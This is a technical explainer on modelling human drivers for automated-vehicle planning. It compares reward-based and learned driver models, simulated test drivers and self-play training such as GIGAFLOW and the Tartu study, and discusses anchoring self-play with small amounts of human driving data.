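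*Model-free* learning uses no driver model. The car tries actions and learns which ones lead to high reward. Here it also lacked the equations of vehicle motion, which the other methods used to plan ahead, and random trial and error seldom produces the precise steering that this merge requires. The approach now works well with far more simulation. *CaRL* (2025) trained a car this way on 500 million simulated samples with a simple reward. The car scored 90.6 out of 100 in reactive traffic, the best of any learned planner in the comparison, though a rule-based planner scored over 92. The surrounding vehicles followed the IDM, so the result depends on having simulated drivers to practise with that take little compute to run.

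### Why the reward model needed no interaction data

Before the comparison, the reward model and the black-box models had learned only from data on a driver alone on the road. They made almost the same predictions at that stage, but their predictions changed differently when the car changed its plan.

In the earlier merge example, each extra metre of initial gap cut the attentive driver's slowdown by 0.4 m/s. A black-box model trained on solitary driving predicts almost no change, because nothing in its data connects the driver's actions with another car's plan. A planner that uses this model therefore treats the driver as a moving obstacle and waits. The reward model, however, includes the car's influence on the driver through a collision feature written by an engineer. As the car moves closer, this feature increases the driver's penalty, which changes the driver's best response.

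The feature also needs a weight, which solitary driving cannot determine. In this experiment the fitted weight was above zero, presumably because of where the fitting started. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that with a different starting point, and data in which the car never influenced the driver, a car using the reward model would have kept waiting too. So the merge came from the engineer's assumptions, not from the solitary recordings. This is fairly encouraging for an engineer without recordings, because a sensible feature and a plausible weight were enough to find the right manoeuvre.

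More data didn't fix the black-box models because it lacked strong reactions from other drivers. The passive recordings contained only mild reactions to a car driving steadily nearby, and the network could not extrapolate from these to a driver making room for a merge. Collecting data with the car's own planner was no better. The model predicted that the driver would not react, so the car waited, and the new recordings contained no strong reactions either. The ideal data avoided this problem, but collecting it required a car that planned with the true driver model. Recordings of people merging in front of one another might also work, as Swamy's group suggest.

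### Eight deliberately wrong drivers

The comparison so far favoured the reward model as much as possible. Every "human" was a simulation, and the original one used exactly the features and the planning method that the reward model assumed. Swamy's group therefore built eight drivers that broke these assumptions. They first trained new models on the altered drivers, then took the models trained on the original driver and tested them on the altered ones:

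| Driver | Change | Models trained on the original driver |
|---|---|---|
| Blind spots | Sees only cars inside two 45° cones | Reward model did better |
| Early swerving | Leaves the lane if the car angles slightly towards it | Both did about as well as before |
| Short foresight | Plans one step ahead instead of five | Reward model did better |
| Different sense of distance | Minds cars ahead and behind more than cars alongside | Not discussed separately |
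| Weaker controls | Half the usual limits on acceleration and turning | Reward model did better |
| Dislikes being in blind spots | Extra penalty that the reward model lacks | Both did about as well as before |
| Panic | Weaker controls, and stops if a car is less than two lengths behind | Reward model did better |
| Aggression | Tries to stay in front of the car | Reward model did better |

Short foresight, weaker controls and panic all made the driver slower, which left more room for the car. The reward model's predictions were wrong, but the car still merged and earned more reward than it had with the original driver. The black-box model did badly with these drivers because its training data included no one driving so slowly. These three cases therefore give little evidence about whether a reward model works when a driver leaves less room than expected.

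When the models were trained on data from the altered drivers, the reward model did better in every case where data was limited. With more data, the black-box models matched it in most cases but never surpassed it. With the aggressive driver, more data did not improve the reward of the car using a black-box model.

### When a wrong prediction helps

Even with the aggressive driver, who should be the reward model's worst case, the car got a higher reward using that model's predictions than using the black-box model's. This happened even though the reward model predicted that the driver would slow down more than they did.

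Suppose, for example, that merging ahead of a human driver gains the car 1 point per second for ten seconds. In the first second, the car also receives a one-time closeness penalty of 4 points if the driver holds speed or 0.5 if the driver slows. The planner plans only one second ahead, and the driver will in fact hold speed.

| Prediction | Value over one second | Decision | Actual value over ten seconds |
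|---|---|---|---|
| Driver holds speed (right) | 1 − 4 = −3 | Wait | 0 |
| Driver slows (wrong) | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | Merge | 10 − 4 = 6 |

The planner undervalues the merge because its horizon is too short, and the wrong prediction offsets this by understating the penalty. With a ten-second horizon, the planner would choose the merge even when the prediction is right.

The two errors cancel only if their sizes match. If the true penalty were 15, the optimistic model would still send the car into the gap, for a total of −5, while the ten-second planner with the right prediction would wait. The experiment also measured success by the car's own reward, so a risky merge that succeeded counted as a good one. Swamy and colleagues warn that a wrong model and a short horizon could combine especially badly in other settings, and they expect black-box models to perform better in general, given enough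 data of the right kind. An engineer who finds that an optimistic driver model improves the car's score should probably lengthen the horizon before trusting the model.

### Perfect predictions and planners that cannot use them

Later work found the same gap between accuracy and usefulness with much larger learned models. In *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025) gave several planners the true future movements of the vehicles around them. On 80 difficult scenes, the planner DTPP scored 37.3 out of 100 with its own predictions, 25.1 with perfect ones and 21.7 with none. On 1,118 more ordinary scenes with replayed traffic, a simple lane-following planner scored 41.1 without predictions, 92.8 when it assumed constant velocity and 93.8 with perfect predictions. The lane-following planner therefore needed some prediction of other vehicles' movements,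 but gained little from a more accurate one.

The lane-following planner had a more basic problem in the difficult scenes. It considered only paths along its own lane, so it could not benefit from knowing that another driver would yield to a merge. Increasing the number of candidate paths from 15 to 60 raised its score only from 41.9 to 43.0, while adding paths that changed lanes raised it to 63.7.

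*Measuring What Matters* (Da, Isele and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations across 9,059 recorded scenes that are harder to interpret. For each of three learned predictors, the car tended to drive slightly better in scenes where the prediction error was larger (correlations of 0.34 to 0.40). Errors in metres may be larger in fast, open traffic, where driving is easier, so this doesn't mean that worse predictions improve driving. The paper's alternative score gives credit for accuracy in simple scenes and for a variety of predicted movements in critical ones. Higher scores were weakly correlated with better driving (0.18 to 0.27). Such a score suits a merge, where the human driver may or may not yield.

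Tests on recordings can still be informative if they score the right thing. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared the published results of eight driving systems on a test without reactive traffic and on one where the system's actions had consequences. A combined score for safety, progress and comfort ranked the systems similarly on both, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The correlation was 0.83 for the progress score alone and 0.45 for the collision score, but with only eight systems that difference could easily be chance. These scores measured the car's own driving, so they don't validate any particular test of a driver model.

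### Drivers to practise with

A driver model can also populate a simulator in which the car learns to drive. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues studied this use in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*. They built eight models of highway drivers. Three combined a standard car-following rule with a rule for changing lanes. Three were neural networks trained to imitate the highD recordings, and two accelerated and steered at random. The last column below compares four quantities with real driving (speed, acceleration, distance to the vehicle ahead and relative speed), and lower means closer:

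| Driver model | Crash rate | Difference from real driving |
|---|---|---|
| Gipps rule | 0% | 0.23 |
| Krauß rule | 0% | 0.29 |
| IDM | 0.06% | 0.31 |
| Plain network | 63% | 0.03 |
| Mixture network | 49% | 0.10 |
| Attention network | 45% | 0.15 |
| Random | 91% | 0.05 |
| Random, sharper steering | 98% | 0.06 |

This measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real distribution to the modelled one. It heavily penalises a model that rarely does what people often do, but only lightly penalises one that also does things people never do. Drivers who steer at random and nearly always crash therefore score as more lifelike than the IDM, because random driving covers almost everything. The measure is also computed separately for each quantity, so it does not show whether the driver brakes at the right moment.

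Jiang and colleagues then trained a car among each of the eight kinds of driver model and tested it among all eight. For the tests, they refitted any models that had been fitted to recordings, using different recordings. The car trained with the plain network did best, and that network also had the lowest difference score. Choosing a model by this score would therefore have worked here, even though the chosen model crashed in 63% of cases. But in a second task, in which a robot took an object from a person's hand, choosing by the same kind of score would have given the worst of six models. Choosing by the Fréchet distance, another common measure, would have given anything from the best highway model to nearly the worst, depending on the size of the network used to summarise the trajectories. No measure was reliable across both tasks and all settings.

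Cars did not always score best when they were trained and tested with the same kind of driver. Among IDM drivers, the car trained with IDM drivers earned 26.9 points, less than cars trained with either of the other rules or any of the three networks. Jiang's group suggest that training with difficult drivers makes the car robust, as long as those drivers' behaviour has some structure. Cars trained with the random drivers did poorly.

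These results don't show that a crash-prone network is the best stand-in for people. Five of the eight kinds of test driver crashed at least 45% of the time, so the average favoured cars that had trained with such drivers. No real person took part in the tests. The networks were also small (the plain one had two layers of 64 units), so their crash rates don't show how learned models perform in general. None of the eight kinds of driver was the sort of reward model a planner would optimise against.

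The choice of simulated driver also affects which planner looks best. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced IDM traffic with learned traffic in a standard benchmark. On its harder scenes, a rule-based planner fell from 75.2 to 67.3 points and a learned one rose from 60.3 to 73.4, which reversed their ranking. An engineer who tests a planner only among simulated drivers that share its assumptions will probably overrate it.

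### Combining the two

A planner can use a learned model to propose what a driver might do and a rough reward to adjust the probabilities. Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Driving is a Game*, start with a network that predicts several paths for each vehicle without considering the car's plan. They then reweight each path:

new probability ∝ P₀ · exp(c·R)

P₀ is the network's probability for the path, R is a simple reward for keeping clear of others, making progress and driving comfortably, and c is the planner's confidence in the adjustment. This is the noisy rationality model with a learned starting point, and c has the same role as β. Suppose the network gives yielding a 20% chance, and yielding scores 2 points more than holding speed once the car starts to merge. With c = 1, the chance of yielding rises to 65%, but with c = 0.1 it rises only to 23%.

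The planner repeats the adjustment for each vehicle in turn, including the car, so that each responds to the others. It raises c for a driver whose movements match the adjusted predictions better than the original ones, and lowers it otherwise. If a driver ignores the car, the planner moves back towards the network's prediction. The method scored 11% higher than the best earlier planners in simulated lane changes through dense traffic. The traffic again followed the IDM, so it is unclear how well the reward describes people's reactions. But it is sensible to use the network for ordinary driving and the reward for reactions to the car, because there are plenty of recordings of ordinary traffic but few of drivers reacting to an assertive car.

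### How accurate the model needs to be

Markkula and Dogar (2022), in *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving*, argue that a model needs to be most accurate about whatever most affects the success of the interaction. They distinguish the responses a person would prefer to give from the wider set that the person could manage. A car that relies on a response people could manage but would not prefer annoys them or slows them down, and one that relies on a response they could not manage may get somebody hurt. They support their position with argument rather than an experiment, and stress that finding out which aspects matter is a research problem in itself.

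In the merge example, an engineer can do part of this work with a calculator. Suppose the car cuts in 10 m ahead and needs a final gap of 15 m. With θv = 1, the driver leaves that much room if θc is at least 0.25. Estimating θc as 2 when it is actually 1 doesn't change the decision, but estimating it as 0.3 when it is actually 0.2 leads the car to merge and end up with too small a gap. With the 1.4-second reaction delay considered earlier, even the attentive driver leaves only 12.4 m, so for this plan the delay matters more than the exact weight.

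Markkula and Dogar also warn against models in which people drive too well. A simple car-following model may be accurate enough for ordinary traffic, but if its drivers never react late or brake too hard, a car that relies on it will not drive defensively enough. Learning the model from data doesn't avoid this problem, because training does not reveal which parts of human behaviour matter to the interaction.

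For an engineer choosing a model, the amount of relevant data matters more than the total:

| Situation | Reasonable starting point |
|---|---|
| The plan works however the driver reacts | Constant velocity |
| No recordings of drivers reacting to this manoeuvre | Reward model with a range of weights and a reaction delay |
| Some such recordings | The same reward model with fitted weights, if its features can describe what people did |
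| Many, including assertive merges | Black-box model, possibly adjusted by a simple reward |

Hours of driving are a poor guide to which row applies, since a thousand hours in which nobody cuts in belong in the second. An engineer can quickly check a model that somebody else has trained by using it to predict the same driver's behavior twice, once with the car staying in its lane and once with the car moving over. If the predictions are the same in scene after scene, the model cannot help with a merge that depends on the driver making room, however accurate it is on recordings. If they differ, the engineer still has to compare the difference with real reactions, because a reward model with a badly chosen weight would also give different predictions.

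## Training against simulated drivers, and adding a little human data

An engineer who has a reward but no recordings can also train many simulated drivers together on a virtual road, where each learns by trial and error to maximise the reward. In *self-play*, all the drivers use the same neural network, so the traffic becomes more skilful as the network does. Like setting a reward's weights by hand, this approach assumes that sensible goals will produce behaviour close enough to a person's. The engineer no longer has to decide how far ahead a driver looks or who reacts to whom, because the drivers learn this during training. The trained network can drive the automated car, stand in for the people around it, or both.

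### How GIGAFLOW trains its drivers

The best-known example is GIGAFLOW, a simulator built at Apple. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used it to simulate 1.6 billion km of driving in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. Each virtual world contains up to 150 road users, from pedestrians to trucks, with random starting points and destinations. The training uses no recordings of human driving.

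The reward has nine terms. Drivers gain points for reaching their goals, staying in their lane and moving forward. They lose points for collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration, reversing, crossing a stop line at a red light, and taking time. The collision term is

R_collision = −(α + 0.1·|v|)

where v is the driver's speed in metres per second and α is a weight between 0 and 3. At 10 m/s, a collision costs the most careless driver 1 point, as much as reaching a goal earns, and the most careful driver 4 points.

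Unlike the rewards described earlier, this one has no penalty for being close to another car. It doesn't need one because the drivers look so far ahead. A reward a minute away still counts for 82% of its value, so a driver who follows too closely is penalised through the collisions this eventually causes. The engineer doesn't have to choose between measuring gaps in metres and in seconds, but nothing ensures that the drivers will keep the gaps people like.

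At the start of each episode, the simulator draws most of each driver's weights at random. Each driver knows only its own weights. One network therefore learns a range of driving styles and has to cope with neighbours who may be cautious or run red lights. Up to 5% of drivers occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues added these drivers so that the network would learn to stay safe without relying on others to cooperate.

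### What the benchmarks measured

They then tested the network on three standard benchmarks without any further training:

| Benchmark | How other vehicles drive | Best earlier score | GIGAFLOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA (average of three sets of routes) | Hand-written rules | 88.3 | 94.7 |
| nuPlan | IDM, along lane centres | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| Waymax | IDM, along recorded paths | 94.3 | 99.2 |

These results are impressive because the earlier systems had been trained or designed for the particular benchmark. On Waymax, the car was in 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The researchers reviewed the collisions and judged only five to be both avoidable and the car's fault.

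The last two benchmarks take only the starting situations from recordings, and in Waymax also the paths. The IDM controls the other vehicles' speed, although the paper's abstract describes the recorded scenes as driving among human drivers. The IDM brakes for whatever is ahead and does not model expectations about who should go first, so these scores show that the car drives competently but provide little evidence about whether people would understand it.

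In another widely quoted result, the network drove 3 million km between incidents, compared with about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers. Every vehicle in that test was a copy of the same network with the same cautious weights, so the figure mostly measures how well the copies avoid incidents with each other.

A fourth test compared the network's driving with human driving in Waymo's recordings. The network scored 0.62 for realism, compared with 0.72 for the recorded drivers, 0.66 for the best learned model and 0.50 for vehicles that never moved. It did well at avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but its speeds were less humanlike than those of any of the models trained on recordings.

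### Why a reward leaves conventions open

Suppose two drivers reach a narrow junction at the same time, one from the left and one from the right. If one waits for the other, the driver who goes first gets 3 points and the driver who goes second gets 2. If both go, they crash and lose 10 points each, and if both wait, neither gains anything.

| | Right driver goes | Right driver waits |
|---|---|---|
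| **Left driver goes** | left −10, right −10 | left 3, right 2 |
| **Left driver waits** | left 2, right 3 | left 0, right 0 |

There are two stable outcomes, or conventions, as in the earlier table of a merging car and a driver. Either the driver from the right always goes first, or the driver from the left does. Each convention earns 5 points in total, so the reward gives no reason to prefer either.

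Which convention emerges depends on chance events early in training. Let p be the probability that the left driver goes. The right driver then expects 3(1 − p) − 10p from going and 2p from waiting, so going is better when p is below 0.2. The same threshold applies to the left driver. If both sides start by going half the time, both learn to wait more often. Once one side drops below 20%, the other learns to go, so the first has to keep waiting, and further training reinforces the convention.

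Now suppose the simulated drivers settle on "left goes first" in a country where people let the right go first. The car averages 2.5 points among copies of itself but −5 among people, because it crashes when it comes from the left (−10) and gets stuck when it comes from the right (0). A real car would often see the other vehicle moving and brake in time, but the engineer would have seen no sign of the problem during training.

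Random reward weights do not solve this problem. They give drivers different penalties for collisions and running red lights, but all the drivers learn through the same network and can still share the same convention.

Self-play became known for its success in games where this hardly matters. In chess, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a strategy that does well against the strongest opponent does at least as well against a weaker one. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) points out that most of the method's successes come from variants of such games, and that driving is probably not one of them. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues note that self-play agents have developed conventions that work poorly with people in the card game Hanabi, the board game Diplomacy and simple traffic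 games.

### What went wrong in Tartu

A team at the University of Tartu in Estonia wants a network trained by self-play to drive a car on the city's streets. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained two networks on a map with 436 km of the city's lanes, using a reward modelled on GIGAFLOW's. Their networks scored between 17 and 30 on the CARLA routes, compared with between 92 and 99 for GIGAFLOW. They then watched the failures to find out why their networks scored so much lower.

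The simulator represents a red light as a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction, and penalises drivers for crossing it. The car sometimes ran the red light without a penalty by swinging into the oncoming lane and around the end of the line. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the team reviewed. Most of the others arose because CARLA also counts a violation if the light changes after a car has crossed the line but before it is fully in the junction. It is not clear why GIGAFLOW's network rarely ran red lights, since as far as the team can tell, its reward treats red lights in much the same way.

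The car also ignored stop signs. The team did not reward stopping at them because their map does not distinguish stop signs from the much more common yield signs. Of 117 violations they reviewed, 62% happened when the car had nobody to give way to. In another 24%, the car stopped for someone, but in the wrong place. In the remaining 14%, it didn't stop and created a dangerous situation. The car had therefore learned fairly well to give way when necessary, but that does not help other drivers who expect it to stop at the sign.

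The most revealing test paired two copies of the network. In 63 scenes, one vehicle approached on a main road and the other on a side road with a yield line, timed so that they would collide if neither reacted. They never collided, but in 59% of the scenes the vehicle on the main road gave way. When the team hid the yield lines from the network, which vehicle went first changed in only one scene. The copies shared a convention that prevented collisions between them but had almost nothing to do with the road markings. A person on the main road would expect the car on the side road to wait, but more often than not it would pull out.

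Sisask and colleagues also conclude that the car relies too much on others to cooperate. For example, it would start to pass a vehicle while another was coming towards it. The car and the oncoming vehicle would then brake and stay stopped, because neither the car nor CARLA's rule-based driver would back up. Outcomes in training also depended on the other driver. In 49% of the collisions, at least one vehicle had a collision weight below 0.1, although only about 19% of pairs would include such a vehicle by chance. GIGAFLOW's blind and erratic drivers were meant to prevent this reliance, but the Tartu paper does not describe using any in training.

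These networks had about a tenth as many parameters as GIGAFLOW's and were not trained on CARLA's maps, so a larger training run would probably fix many of the failures, but not the missing reward for stop signs. The team also says that some rewards are hard to write. For example, they have not found a general way to compute whether a vehicle has yielded. They suggest combining self-play with human data.

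### Anchoring self-play to human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues tried this combination in June 2026 and measured how much human data it takes. Their simple reward gives +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. They criticise GIGAFLOW's nine reward terms as laborious to tune, and rely on the human data for the finer points of driving.

The method has two steps. First, they train a small network to imitate a few recordings of human driving. This network, the *anchor*, gives a probability τ(a) for each action a in any situation. They then freeze it and train a new network π by self-play, minimising

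L = L_RL + λ · average of D(τ, π)

D(τ, π) = Σ τ(a) · log(τ(a) / π(a))

L_RL is the usual self-play objective, which falls as the driver earns more reward. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which mainly penalises a model for rarely doing what people often do. The average covers the situations the simulated drivers get into, and λ is 0.075.

In the junction example, suppose that people coming from the left wait 90% of the time. D is then 0.14 for a network that waits 99% of the time, and 3.8 for one that has learned the opposite convention and waits 1% of the time. Since the reward is the same under both conventions, even a penalty with a small weight can determine which one the network learns. This is probably part of why so little data is enough.

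The anchor does not need to drive well. An anchor trained on 30 minutes of data reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road in only 37% of test scenes, but the network trained by self-play with that anchor did so in 97%. The network learns to drive skilfully from the reward, and the anchor is needed only to steer it towards the human way of driving among the many skilful ones.

### How much the human data helped

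The main test used 10,000 recorded Waymo scenes not used in training. The network drove one car, and everyone else repeated their recorded movements. A collision counted as the car's fault if the car was moving towards a vehicle in front of it.

| Training | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | none | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
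| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Imitation | 52 days (full dataset) | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

Adding half an hour of human driving data cut the at-fault collision rate by two-thirds, to less than half that of an imitation model trained on the full dataset. Adding more data made no clear difference to the at-fault collision rate. The collisions also became milder, with the share in which the car's speed changed by more than 15 mph falling from 23.3% to 2.0%.

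But with human data, the car left the road about twice as often. It arrived without colliding or leaving the road in 96.7% of scenes with no human data and 96.8% with 30 minutes of it, so the data mainly replaced one kind of failure with another. That is still an improvement if most of the road departures are minor, but the paper does not report how serious they were.

Some of the benefit has little to do with conventions. With the simple reward alone, the car rushed, because earlier rewards counted for more and nothing penalised speed. It finished a scene in 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 for the anchored version. A reward term for speed or comfort might have slowed it down without any recordings. Cornelisse and colleagues did not test GIGAFLOW's longer reward in the same scenes, so we can't tell whether half an hour of data works better than careful reward design or just takes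 less work.

They also report that the anchored cars keep longer gaps, avoid cutting in and yield at intersections. They judged this by watching videos and did not count who went first, which the Tartu team did. The 30 minutes consist of about 200 nine-second clips of expert drivers driving Waymo's vehicles, and many scenes in this dataset involve no real interaction. The clips are probably too few to determine who yields to whom in every situation.

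### Replayed drivers do not react

As in the earlier highway test, replayed drivers cannot brake or make room for the car. Some scenes are therefore too hard, and others don't test whether people would respond as the car expects, which is what matters most for a merge.

A car can also do well in replay but worse among drivers who react to it. When Cornelisse and colleagues trained a network directly against replayed drivers, its at-fault rate in replay was 0.2–0.3%, lower than that of any version in the table. The rate was 0.8–1.2% when the network drove among copies of itself, which all react to one another.

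They also picked out the 200 scenes in which the car's path crossed the most other paths, and ran these with both replayed and IDM drivers:

| Human driving used | At-fault, replayed drivers | At-fault, IDM drivers |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| 52 days (imitation only) | 2.7% | not tested |

With 30 minutes or 3 hours of human data, the lead over imitation disappears. Against IDM drivers, which react, the version with 3 hours is hardly better than the one with none. IDM drivers are a poor substitute for people, so this does not show that the anchor fails with real drivers. A test with people in a driving simulator, like the ones Sadigh ran, would be more informative than another thousand replayed scenes.

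All of these self-play runs, including those described as using "no human data", took their road layouts, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recorded scenes. This variety mattered a great deal. With the same 30 minutes of human driving but only 10 scenes to practise in, the at-fault rate was 14%. An engineer who copies the method therefore needs a large collection of realistic traffic situations as well as half an hour of driving. Such snapshots are cheaper to collect than demonstrations, and GIGAFLOW did without them, using random starting points on eight synthetic maps.

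### Going without demonstrations

*TerraZero* (2026) sees less need for human driving data, arguing that penalties for departing from human behaviour keep self-play from exploring beyond the recorded driving. *SPACeR* (2025) instead considers divergence from human behaviour one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, so it anchors its simulated drivers to a large model trained on human driving.

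*DriveZero* (2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi, is the strongest recent case for doing without demonstrations. Its driving network learns by trial and error in scenes built from recordings, without imitating the people in them. On nuPlan with reactive traffic, the network scored 94.3, slightly above GIGAFLOW's 93.8. When the other vehicles followed their recordings instead, it scored 95.2, beating the 93.5 scored by a replay of the human driver's trajectory.

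In the standard version, the network controls only the automated car, and most other vehicles follow the IDM or their recordings. Using self-play, where the network also controls some of the other vehicles, made little difference on nuPlan. Xiaomi's engineers attribute this to the benchmark, whose IDM traffic does not reward natural interaction. They used self-play in the version for real roads because rule-based and replayed vehicles don't respond as real drivers do. A small fleet has driven this version in real traffic, including on a crowded city road. This goes further than the other self-play studies, which stayed in simulation, but the report gives no collision or takeover figures for these drives.

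Self-play networks usually receive exact positions and speeds, which a real car has to infer from its sensors. Recent work is reducing this problem. *TerraTransfer* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a driver by self-play with randomised reward weights, then trains a camera-based network to choose the same actions, without using any recorded human trajectory as a target. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) runs self-play directly on simple rendered images. Neither method affects which convention the drivers learn, since a camera-based copy of a driver that lets the car on the left go first will do the same.

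The objection in *TerraZero* partly applies to the automated car's own driving, because a car held close to human habits may also pick up bad ones. It applies much less to the simulated drivers around the car, which are meant to behave as people do. An engineer can therefore keep the simulated drivers close to whatever recordings of human driving exist and let the car learn freely among them. If those recordings include people settling who goes first, the car then has to fit human conventions to earn its reward.
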